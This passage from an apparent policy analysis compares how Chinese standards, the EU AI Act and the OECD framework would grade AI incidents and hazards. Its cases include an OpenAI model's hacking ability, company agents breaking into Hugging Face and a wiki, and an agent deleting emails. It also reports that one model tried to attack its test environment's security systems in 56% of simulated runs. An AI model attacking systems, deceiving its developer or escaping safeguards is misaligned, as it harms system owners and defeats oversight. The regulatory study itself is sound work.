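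However, the Standard's categories include security hazards, which by their nature come before harm. An assessor could find several of them in OpenAI's announcements.

The two browser flaws are the clearest case, because vulnerabilities are a named subcategory. But they are in someone else's software, and they would be the same hazard if a human researcher had found them. A record of them would not show that a model capable of finding more now exists.

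Weaknesses in the developer's own security would also fit. Some internal work with Astra did not meet the new security rules, and a test machine with more network access than the rules allow is a faulty configuration.

Astra's ability fits the Standard's category much less well. Chinese safety rules have a separate term, *weixianyuan* (危险源) or "hazard source", for things that are dangerous in themselves. A Shenzhen standard on city safety risks defines it as a root or condition that could cause injury or ill health, and includes dangerous substances and whatever contains them. A full chlorine tank is a hazard source even if nothing is wrong with it, whereas a rusty valve on the tank is a *yinhuan*, the word used in the category's name. *Yinhuan* describes a gap in Astra's safeguards better than it describes the ability itself.

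The only subcategory left is the one for other hazards, and the grade is general. Even if the developer's systems were particularly important, the loss would be minor at most and there would be no social harm, so the 2007 rule gives min(1 + 0 + 3, 4) = 4.

Counting the developer's losses from acting on the finding would raise the grade, but a developer that ignored the same test result would lose nothing and get a lower grade. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. For a company of its size, a delay of several weeks probably costs far more than 5 million yuan, where the annex's loss thresholds begin.

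The Measures would not require a report, because their definition of an incident also requires harm, and the annex's catch-all for threats applies only to incidents. The official form has a box for security hazards, but the reporting website offers only the top three grades, so a developer that wanted to report anyway would have to claim a severity it could not justify.

The Guide offers little more, because its grading assumes a service in use. The model would become one on the day of its release, and an assessor could reasonably call it "important", but business loss and social harm would still be zero. The finding would therefore stay below "relatively major", the level at which the Guide's triggers for immediate reporting start.

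### Should a grade wait for harm?

Chinese rules mostly grade incidents by their results. For example, under the industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents, an event must harm national security, the public interest or somebody's lawful rights to count as an incident, and its grade depends on how far the harm reaches and how serious it is.

There is a good argument for grading incidents by their consequences. Officials can observe these, and companies can't easily manipulate them. Requiring actual harm also spares the authorities reports about everything that might go wrong, and software can go wrong in many ways. If these claims are right, the Standard is correct to give Astra the lowest grade or none.

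Consequences are easy to observe when a service goes down or a company pays a repair bill, but much harder when the harm happens elsewhere, as in the "detection asymmetry" that Gomez and colleagues describe. An ability can be easier to check. For example, testers could repeat Astra's browser attack and see whether it ran a command on the target machine. But nobody can observe how likely the ability is to cause damage. Observability is therefore a reason to grade by consequences only if a grade should measure damage, which is the point in dispute.

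The claim about manipulation is stronger. An operator can skew its estimate of a loss, but invoices and outage logs limit by how much. A developer that rates its own model writes the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the result, and the simplest way for it to avoid a bad result is not to run the test. OpenAI's definition depends on words like "many" and "hardened", which leave room for judgement. The developer can also rewrite its policy. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

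OpenAI did publish a finding that slowed it down, although a Critical rating is also good publicity for the product's capabilities. Most of the problem would go away if an outside body set the threshold and ran the tests.

Whether a duty to report would produce too many reports depends on the threshold. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, so a duty to report at that level would have produced one report in nearly three years. A duty at the High level would have produced at least two in 2026 alone. The number would grow, because once one model has crossed a threshold, most of its successors and rivals will probably cross it too, and each new report would give the authorities less information than the last.

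Waiting for harm is most dangerous when nobody can undo it. Gomez and colleagues think an alarm before harm is justified if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Astra clearly meets only the third condition, since OpenAI could see what the model could do, while the owners of hospitals and power grids would see any damage. OpenAI had time to act because it controlled the model and could pause work on it, and harm was likely only if its safeguards failed. If a thief had copied the model's weights, all three conditions might hold, so by this test the theft would justify an emergency report much more clearly than the discovery of what Astra could do.

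### Nuclear plants, smallpox and deceptive models

Some schemes outside China rank or report events before they cause much harm. The best known is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created in 1990. China's nuclear regulator also uses it. The scale has seven levels, with incidents at levels 1 to 3 and accidents at levels 4 to 7.

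INES rates an event by its effects on people and the environment, by the state of the radiation barriers inside the plant, and by "defence in depth", the layers of protection remaining between a fault and a disaster. An event that only weakens these layers can be rated no higher than level 3. A 1989 fire at the Vandellós nuclear plant in Spain, which disabled safety systems but released no radioactivity, was rated level 3.

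An AI version of INES would count the layers of protection between a model's ability and the outside world. OpenAI's layers for Astra include training the model to refuse harmful requests, software that screens for misuse, monitoring, isolated test environments and restricted access. In early August some of OpenAI's internal work with Astra did not meet its own new rules, so an assessor might give a low rating. By 1 September OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release, so the rating would fall to zero, even though the evidence about Astra's ability had become stronger.

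INES rates the loss of protection, not the power of a reactor, so it suits the weeks before the Hugging Face attack better than it suits Astra. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service would have counted as a failed layer of protection and could have received a grade before the attack began.

The approach is harder to apply to AI because the layers are less reliable and less independent than those of a reactor. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a model that refuses 91.5% of these requests counts as a sound or damaged layer is a matter of judgement. A prompt that gets past the model may also get past the screening software.

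Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, by contrast, countries must notify the organisation of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. The fixed list lets officials act while they still know very little, without first estimating how far an outbreak will spread.

The rule applies regardless of the number of victims, but there must be at least one. A closer match for Astra would be a forgotten vial of smallpox virus in a laboratory freezer, with nobody infected. The list also works because laboratories can identify smallpox and agree on what it is. There is no agreed test for a critical cyber ability, and another company could set a different threshold.

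Gomez and colleagues based their list of conditions for immediate escalation on the WHO rule. Astra meets none of them, because the model had not helped anyone build a weapon, nobody had stolen it, and OpenAI had not lost control of it. Under their scheme, the finding would probably need no international response. They reached the same result for an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They gave the middle result, an alert, to an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which caused limited harm but could have caused much more.

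A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer is also a trigger under California's SB 53, even without confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues conclude that it is the law's only such trigger. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if death, injury or property damage follows.

The deception trigger depends on what a model has done, not on what it could do, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI did not report that Astra had deceived the company, and found that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulated version of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

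Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess dangerous capabilities. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California therefore treats a finding like Astra's as something to assess and disclose, and reserves incident reports for events.

### How much the probability matters

Another option is to grade a finding by the harm the capability is likely to cause. A regulator could then compare a dangerous capability with an actual break-in on the same scale.

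Suppose that a Chinese developer finds that its unreleased model has Astra's abilities. An assessor decides that the worst realistic outcome is an attack that costs hospitals and factories 2 billion yuan. The expected loss is

*E* = *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the probability of the attack in the next year and *L* is the loss if it happens. The assessor then compares *E* with the annex's thresholds for direct economic loss.

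| Probability of the attack | Expected loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 million yuan | General |
| 0.25% | 5 million yuan | Relatively major |
| 1% | 20 million yuan | Major |
| 5% | 100 million yuan | Particularly major |

A change in probability from 0.25% to 5% moves the finding from the lowest reportable grade to the highest. There is little history to base that probability on, because nobody has yet carried out such an attack with a model this capable.

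Breaking the estimate into steps does not help much, because reasonable assessors can still reach very different grades. For the attack to happen, somebody has to get past the safeguards, choose a valuable target and defeat its defenders. An assessor who gives each step a 10% chance gets 0.1% overall and grades the finding as general. One who gives each step a 40% chance gets 6.4%, or an expected loss of 128 million yuan, and grades it as particularly major.

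The size of the loss is also uncertain. At a probability of 0.2%, a loss of 2 billion yuan gives an expected loss of 4 million yuan, which is graded as a general incident, while a loss of 20 billion yuan gives 40 million yuan, which is graded as major.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government-linked institute that tested coding models in 2025, has proposed a ranking that shows the same effect. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT sets governance priorities by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gives loss of control over highly advanced AI a medium-low priority because it considers the event unlikely soon, although the harm would be very severe. It gives data leaks from chatbots a medium priority because they are common, though they do much less damage. Someone who thought loss of control was likely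 within five years would reverse the order.

Such estimates can also go out of date quickly. The same issue of the newsletter describes PACEbench, a hacking test from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions. None of the seven leading models tested got past real defences such as web application firewalls, which block malicious web traffic. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. Less than a year later, Astra was breaking out of a hardened browser. The tests differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but an assessor who had based a probability estimate on PACEbench would have needed to revise it.

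### Chinese tools that rank risk in advance

Chinese institutions have developed risk scales that do not depend on an incident. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) called for grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and for registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold. It also warned of cyber weapons that automatically discover and exploit vulnerabilities, a danger very close to Astra's ability.

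Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, the same date as the Guide. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the update as a move from a declaration to an instruction manual, with measures such as kill switches, shared risk databases and ways to return to an earlier version of a model. CAC's announcement says the new version is "exploring risk grading methods". According to Zhang and colleagues, Version 2.0 assesses risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale.

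The table shows how these factors might apply to a model like Astra. The ratings are illustrative.

| Factor | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Tests inside the company | Security work for outside customers |
| Level of intelligence | Very high | Very high |
| Scale | A few teams | Possibly millions of users |

The level of intelligence is the useful addition, because none of the Standard's grading elements corresponds to it. The other factors depend on how people use the model, so an unreleased model would still score low on them. Low scores make sense for a risk that grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less sense for a cyber ability, since a single thief or escaped agent could cause severe damage before the model had any customers.

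The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, ranks models by what they can do. Its "yellow lines" act as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

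The framework covers cyber attacks, biological threats and loss of control. One of its red lines for biology is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and it lists existing tests of biological knowledge that can be used to check for this. It also recommends predicting a model's abilities before training begins, based on how earlier models improved with size.

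If the framework's cyber lines resemble OpenAI's threshold, Astra would have crossed at least a yellow line. The developer would then know what to do, but the framework is voluntary, and crossing a line triggers protective measures rather than a report to CAC.

### Zhang and colleagues' proposal

Zhang and colleagues want China to require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, commits to testing for them, and says what protection it will add if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example.

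Zhang and colleagues would build the requirement into the registration that CAC already demands for public AI services. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a provider has to document its training data and its plan for monitoring the service, and its model has to pass tests for the 31 risks. The proposal would also require a frontier safety policy and tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy would have to name several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, so that the developer has a plan before a model reaches them. Developers could use the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published. The government could let developers set their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe the measures for each threshold.

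China has a precedent. In a February 2024 draft of its basic security requirements, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons.

The Astra case offers some support for the proposal. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before any model reached it, and within a day of concluding that Astra might have done so, the company announced a pause and stricter controls. It still had to spend several weeks strengthening and testing its safeguards, so the advance planning mainly helped it decide when to stop.

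Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such policies deal only with risks that developers can foresee and measure, and that the policies depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their promises. They add that self-regulation can lead to secrecy and under-reporting, that government control can produce rigid rules, and that the policies help mostly before an emergency and less during response and recovery.

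At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety policies of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. They use this and Anthropic's retreat to argue that a binding rule would work better than promises. The evidence does show that promises are weak, but not that Chinese regulators could judge whether a company's tests were any good.

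A more serious gap is that only public services have to register. A rule that takes effect at registration would not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and would cover Astra only after the most dangerous period of internal testing.

### Turning a risk level into an incident grade

CAICT's study of coding models is the closest Chinese parallel to the Astra finding. *AI Safety in China* reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. A "high risk" rating does not necessarily correspond to a "major incident".

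The conversion would mislead the officials who had to act on it. A major grade normally puts a provincial government in command of the response, but here there would be no systems to restore and no victims to help. The Measures also require a review within 30 days of closing an incident, but Astra's ability lasts as long as the model does, so the case could not be closed while the model exists.

Chinese hospitals grade medical incidents on a scale that includes hazards. The version published by Fujian province's health commission has four classes. Class I is for events that kill a patient, class II for events that injure one, class III for mistakes that do no harm, and class IV for conditions that could cause a mistake but have not yet done so. This is a sensible way to collect warnings, because staff can report a confusing drug label on the same form as an overdose. But every hazard goes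 in the lowest class, however dangerous it is, so Astra would rank below a wrong pill that did the patient no harm.

Workplace safety avoids this problem by ranking hazards separately from accidents. Chinese ministries publish criteria for deciding which hazards are "major" in chemical plants, fireworks factories, fishing boats, hospitals and elsewhere. An inspector checks the site against the criteria without having to estimate the probability of an explosion. A regulator could write a similar list for AI, with entries such as "can break out of a hardened browser without human help".

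Financial regulation comes closest to converting possible harm into a grade. The grading rules for data incidents at banks and insurers let possible harm raise a grade once an incident has occurred. A leak of sensitive data can be major if it seriously threatens several institutions and could interrupt their business, even if it hasn't yet done so. Any leak of "core data", the most sensitive legal class, is particularly major whatever its consequences. That grade depends on which data leaked, which is easier to establish than how someone will use the data.

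The same logic would work for the theft of an AI model, which the Standard would otherwise grade mostly by the company's losses. If the model's risk level counted towards the importance of the affected object, officials could grade the theft of a Critical model above that of a simple translation model. The developer would have assessed the risk level before the theft, so officials would not have to estimate it during the emergency.

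A warning fits a capability that nobody has stolen or misused better than a grade does. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, responded to Astra with *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a warning issued on 4 September that told system administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. ThaiCERT did not need to decide whether an incident had happened. CNCERT could issue a similar warning under China's national standard on cybersecurity warnings, but only if it knew about the finding, and a Chinese developer with a model like Astra would have no clear duty to report it.

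A warning does not stop a developer from continuing. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI systems, subject to strict criteria. *AI Safety in China* reports that Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. If the State Council got this power, a risk level would be a much better trigger than an incident grade, because the grade would be assigned only after the harm that the suspension was meant to prevent.

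## The same incidents under the EU AI Act and the OECD framework

The EU AI Act and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets voluntary standards on AI, define an AI incident by the harm it does to people, rights, infrastructure and property. The Standard starts with damage to a network, a system or data. The same event can therefore be serious under the EU AI Act and too small to report under the Standard, or the reverse.

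### What the EU counts as serious

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of four results:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
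- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The link between the AI system and the harm can be indirect. If a chatbot recommends too much painkiller for a child, and a parent gives that dose and it makes the child gravely ill, the incident qualifies under (a).

The word "irreversible" narrows (b). Under the Measures' annex, a complete outage of critical infrastructure is graded particularly major after six hours. If engineers fully restore the service in the seventh hour, (b) doesn't apply, although deaths or damage during the outage could still qualify under (a) or (d).

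Result (c) is the hardest to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out which signs of a breach would appear in its own data.

The Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025, with a reporting template. The draft narrows (c) to significant interference with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Unfairly rejecting one applicant would probably not count as an incident for a recruitment tool, but unfairly rejecting thousands might.

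According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. An agent that ignores its instructions fits "unexpected behaviour" better than any of the Standard's ten categories, but the behaviour must also lead to one of the four results to meet the test.

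The guidance reduces duplication for companies that already report under other EU laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers of high-risk systems already covered by equivalent rules on cybersecurity, financial firms or critical services generally have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. A bank whose AI system crashes would therefore report the crash to its financial regulator.

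### Two reporting duties

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools or safety parts in machines, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

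Article 55 doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. The deadlines below are taken from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Result | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
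| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the provider also sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The provider may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. A platform in Grok's position could therefore file one report on millions of images, which neither the Measures nor the Standard clearly allows.

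The five-day deadline fits awkwardly with Article 3(49), because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four results. A company could argue that a break-in without serious harm needs no report, but it would risk a fine from the Commission of up to 3% of worldwide turnover if it provides general-purpose models. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also makes reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

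### Did the Omnibus delay Article 73?

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act to postpone its obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that other EU laws already regulate.

It is less clear whether the date for Article 73 also moved. The new dates are for obligations in Chapter III of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the duty to report began in August 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

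However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules in Chapter III determine which systems are high-risk. If those rules do not yet apply, no provider has a high-risk system to report on, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

The Omnibus does not change Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. According to Orrick, the AI Office will also receive serious-incident reports under the Omnibus about AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and about systems inside very large online platforms. Reports of a fault in such a product would then go to one office in Brussels, whereas under the Measures each victim reports to the authority for its own type of organisation.

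### The OECD's five classes

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
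- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD adds two distinctions to this list, one between actual and possible harm and one between degrees of harm.

| Degree of harm | It could plausibly happen | It has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the harms listed | Hazard | Incident |
| A serious form of them, such as a death | Serious hazard | Serious incident |
| Disruption of a whole community or society that may exceed its ability to cope | Serious hazard | Disaster |

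Under the OECD framework, a near miss is a hazard. Deliberate misuse counts as "use", so a deepfake or a spying campaign can be an incident. Financial loss counts as harm to property. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one, but Perset and Aranda don't say how many, and they leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction.

The OECD aligned its definition of a serious incident with the nearly final text of the EU AI Act, so the two are similar. The OECD's is slightly wider because it also covers labour rights, intellectual property and harm to communities.

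### The common reporting framework

The OECD's reporting form has 29 fields. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 candidate fields from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appear in at least three of the sources and added nineteen to fill gaps. The seven mandatory fields are in bold.

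| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Basic facts | **Title**; **description**; **how the AI system relates to the incident**; **who is submitting the report**; date of first known occurrence; country; **supporting material**; name and version of the system; its developer or deployer |
| Harm | **Severity**; **type of harm**; amount of harm; use in an unintended or wrongful way |
| People and planet | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which OECD AI principles are relevant |
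| Economic context | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | Link to the training data |
| Model | Link to the model; usage rights; link to interaction between several AI systems |
| Task | What the system does; its highest level of autonomy |
| Other | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

The OECD framework makes the date, the country and the name of the AI system optional. This suits a form that anyone can fill in, because a person who finds a fake nude of herself may not know which tool made it. But a regulator who wants to find every failure of one product can't rely on optional fields. The OECD lets other bodies that use the framework make more fields mandatory.

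The OECD framework only complements national rules, so it imposes no duty even on OECD members. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI, the group of countries that approved the framework in December 2024. The published list of contributors includes people from India, Brazil and Singapore, which are also outside the OECD, but nobody from a Chinese institution.

The OECD framework still has some connection to China. The OECD's incident monitor collects cases from the press, including Chinese reports about OpenClaw, and the World Internet Conference's definition of an AI incident covers much the same harms as the OECD's. Chinese officials could use the OECD's form without joining any organization, and they would find its main ideas familiar.

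### The five cases side by side

The table treats each event as if all three schemes applied to it. The Chinese grades come from the 2007 rule, except in the espionage case, which is graded using the Measures' annex and invented losses. The EU and OECD columns are judgements, since no authority has published a ruling on any of the cases.

| Case | Chinese category and grade | EU status and deadline | OECD class |
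|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes Summer Yue's emails | Data security; general at most | Not serious; no report | Incident, or a hazard if she stopped it in time |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Network attack; general or relatively major | Probably serious; 5 days | Incident, perhaps serious |
| GTG-1002 spies on thirty organisations with Claude | Network attack; a separate grade for each victim, from general to particularly major | Probably serious; 5 days | Serious incident |
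| Grok undresses people in photographs | Information content; general for one image, probably major for all of them | Serious, as a breach of fundamental rights; 15 days | Serious incident |
| OpenAI discovers Astra's hacking ability | Security hazard; general, if it is an incident at all | Not serious; no report | Serious hazard |

None of the five cases clearly involves a high-risk system, so Article 73 would probably not apply to any of them even in 2028. The EU column depends on Article 55, which binds the model's developer. OpenClaw's maintainers develop an agent, not a model, so they would have no duty under it.

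The Hugging Face entry has legal support. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

One reason to share that worry is that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and the Act exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally, including four ways to read the Act as covering them. The exemption is harder to claim here because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The case for reporting would be weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone.

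### Harm to systems and harm to people

The schemes differ most on deaths and injuries. If a chatbot persuades a user to take a fatal dose of medicine, the EU and the OECD both class the death as a serious incident, and a developer that has signed the EU's Code has ten days to report it. China's Measures do not clearly require a report.

The opposite happens when a system fails and nobody gets hurt. If a fault in an AI company's servers costs it 6 million yuan in refunds and repairs, the annex grades the incident as relatively major, and the company has four hours to report it. The EU might not consider this serious harm to property, and if the cause was a broken cooling pump, it is doubtful that the event is an AI incident.

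Each approach suits its users. A cybersecurity office needs to know which systems are down, whatever the cause, while an AI regulator needs to know which products hurt people. China's Guide partly serves the second purpose because it counts harmful output as an incident, but it has an element for business loss and none for loss of life.

### Four grades and one threshold

China's standards sort incidents into four grades, while the EU AI Act only separates serious incidents from the rest. The EU test is quicker to apply but reveals little about scale, since an incident that kills one person has the same status and reporting deadline as one that kills a thousand.

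A conversion table might seem to solve this, with "general" translated as "incident", "relatively major" as "serious incident" and so on. Two examples show why it can't work:

- **A single death.** A chatbot's advice kills one person. The OECD calls this a serious incident. In China, it reaches a reportable grade only if an assessor uses the annex's catch-all.
- **An affordable loss.** An AI pricing tool costs a large online shop 6 million yuan, which the shop can easily pay. The OECD would probably call this an ordinary incident. Under the annex, it is relatively major.

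The OECD ranks the death above the loss and the annex ranks them the other way around, so no conversion table can preserve both rankings.

The highest grades don't match either. A leak of 100 million people's phone numbers is a "particularly major" incident in China, but it would rarely exceed a society's ability to cope, so it usually would not be an OECD "disaster".

The AI Act has no numerical thresholds like China's, but other EU law does. According to Gomez and colleagues, the financial law DORA has thresholds for the number of clients, and for incidents that last more than 24 hours, affect at least two member states or cost more than €100,000. At about eight yuan to the euro, €100,000 is 800,000 yuan, less than a sixth of the annex's lowest threshold. Gomez and colleagues prefer such measurable limits to the AI Act's legal wording, and a Chinese regulator would probably agree with them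 on this.

### Hours and days

Under the Measures, operators have between one and four hours to report. Under the EU's AI rules, providers have between two and fifteen days.

This is partly because the EU deals with cyber incidents under separate laws, which also set deadlines in hours. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the period starts once the manufacturer has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a severe incident or an active exploit has occurred. Under the most plausible reading of the Measures, the period starts earlier, because time spent on assessment counts towards the deadline.

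Reporting deadlines measured in days suit harm to people better than deadlines measured in hours. When a patient dies after a doctor has followed an AI system's advice, it may take a week to find out whether the advice contributed to the death. The Chinese approach allows for some delay, because an operator can send a partial report first and add the cause within 72 hours, but that may still be too short for a medical investigation.

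Reporting deadlines measured in days work poorly when an agent is still running. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, less than the Code's five-day limit. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the Code would have given it until 25 July to report. Ordinary Chinese operators have only four hours, but the Measures would probably not have bound OpenAI at all. The Code's slower deadline does apply to OpenAI, the one company that could have stopped the agents.

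Article 55 is vaguer than either, since it requires reports only "without undue delay". OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about the German wiki that its agents took over in the spring. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the requirement. A deadline in hours or days would at least make a late report easy to recognise.

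### Unlawful content

All three schemes can treat false medical advice or a sexual deepfake as harmful. The OECD counts hate speech and disinformation as violations of rights, while the Standard has an information content category for them.

The Guide differs from the EU AI Act and the OECD framework on political content. If a chatbot told users that Taiwan is a successful democracy, the Guide might call for an immediate report because of its rule on core socialist values. The answer would not fit any of the harms listed by the EU or the OECD. A European official might even object to a filter that blocked it, since removing lawful political speech could interfere with a fundamental right.

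The EU also deals with some unlawful content by banning the product that makes it. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will prohibit AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. According to Orrick, the ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The second group would probably have included Grok as it worked in early January 2026.

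The ban applies to the product rather than to each image, so it avoids the question of how many images make one incident. But the authorities still depend on Article 55 to learn that something has gone wrong, and on the provider accepting that its images breached fundamental rights.

### Hazards

Only the OECD framework has a full set of classes for harm that has not happened. The Standard's security hazard category mostly covers networks, and the AI Act has nothing comparable.

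Astra fits the OECD's classes best. Its ability to break out of a hardened browser could plausibly lead to attacks on hospitals, which would make it a serious hazard. Perset and Aranda add that a hazard includes elements of a model's design, training and operating context, not just the model itself. An assessor should therefore describe the hazard as a model with this ability being used without adequate safeguards, as briefly happened in some internal work at OpenAI.

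The OECD can use a low threshold such as "could plausibly lead" because nobody has to report to it. If China required reports within four hours under the same wording, developers would have to file one for almost every capable model.

Hennis counts three places where the EU's Code of Practice mentions near misses, although the Act itself never does. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must reassess its safety framework. It must also consider near misses when identifying risks and when updating the Model Report, which explains the model's risks to the AI Office. Near misses may therefore reach the AI Office through the Model Report, but they do not start a reporting deadline.

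The German wiki incident was a borderline case under Article 3(49). Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and Hennis doubts that the event met any of the article's four conditions. OpenAI reported it anyway. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad after the company had promised to disclose more. If so, public pressure led to the report as much as the law did, and a less prominent company might not have reported the incident.

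### Matching the fields

A Chinese incident report and an OECD report overlap a good deal, but the Chinese report is about the damaged system, while the OECD report is about the AI system that caused the damage.

| Chinese report under the Measures | Closest OECD field | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and affected system | Who is submitting the report; developer or deployer | Partly: the affected system may not be the AI system |
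| Time and place | Date; country | Well, but with less detail |
| Type of incident | Type of harm | Badly: one describes the event, the other its result |
| Grade | Severity | Badly: the scales rank incidents differently |
| Harm so far | Description; amount of harm; who was affected | Well |
| Measures taken and planned response | Actions taken | Well |
| How the situation may develop | Additional information | Only as free text |
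| First analysis of the cause | How the AI system relates to the incident; links to the model, data or other AI systems | Well, if the operator knows that AI was involved |
| Clues to the source | Supporting material | Partly |
| Ransom demand, preserved scene, requests for help | None | Only as free text |
| None | Name and version of the AI system; task; level of autonomy; breadth of deployment; steps to reproduce | Only if the operator adds them |

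The most important gap is that the Chinese form has no equivalent of the third mandatory OECD field, which records how the AI system relates to the incident. An operator that files within four hours may not know that an AI agent was involved, and its report would then lack a mandatory answer when converted to the OECD format.

### A ministry's report, converted and converted back

We can add invented details to the earlier example of the ministry whose AI agent deleted a week of licensing records. The deletion happens in Beijing at 9:40 on 3 March 2026. The records belong to 18,000 applicants, and the ministry pays 25 million yuan to rebuild them, which makes the incident major under the annex.

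An official then copies the final report into the OECD's form, and a second official, who has seen only that form, turns it back into a Chinese report.

| Item | Ministry's report | OECD form | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident | Data security | Harm to property and to the public interest | Unclear, because several types of incident cause such harm |
| Severity | Major | Incident | Unclear without the loss figure |
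| Time | 3 March, 9:40 | 3 March | 3 March |
| Place | Beijing | China | China |
| Loss | 25 million yuan | 25 million yuan, in an optional field | 25 million yuan, if the first official filled it in |
| Outage | Five hours | No field; perhaps in the description | Perhaps a sentence |
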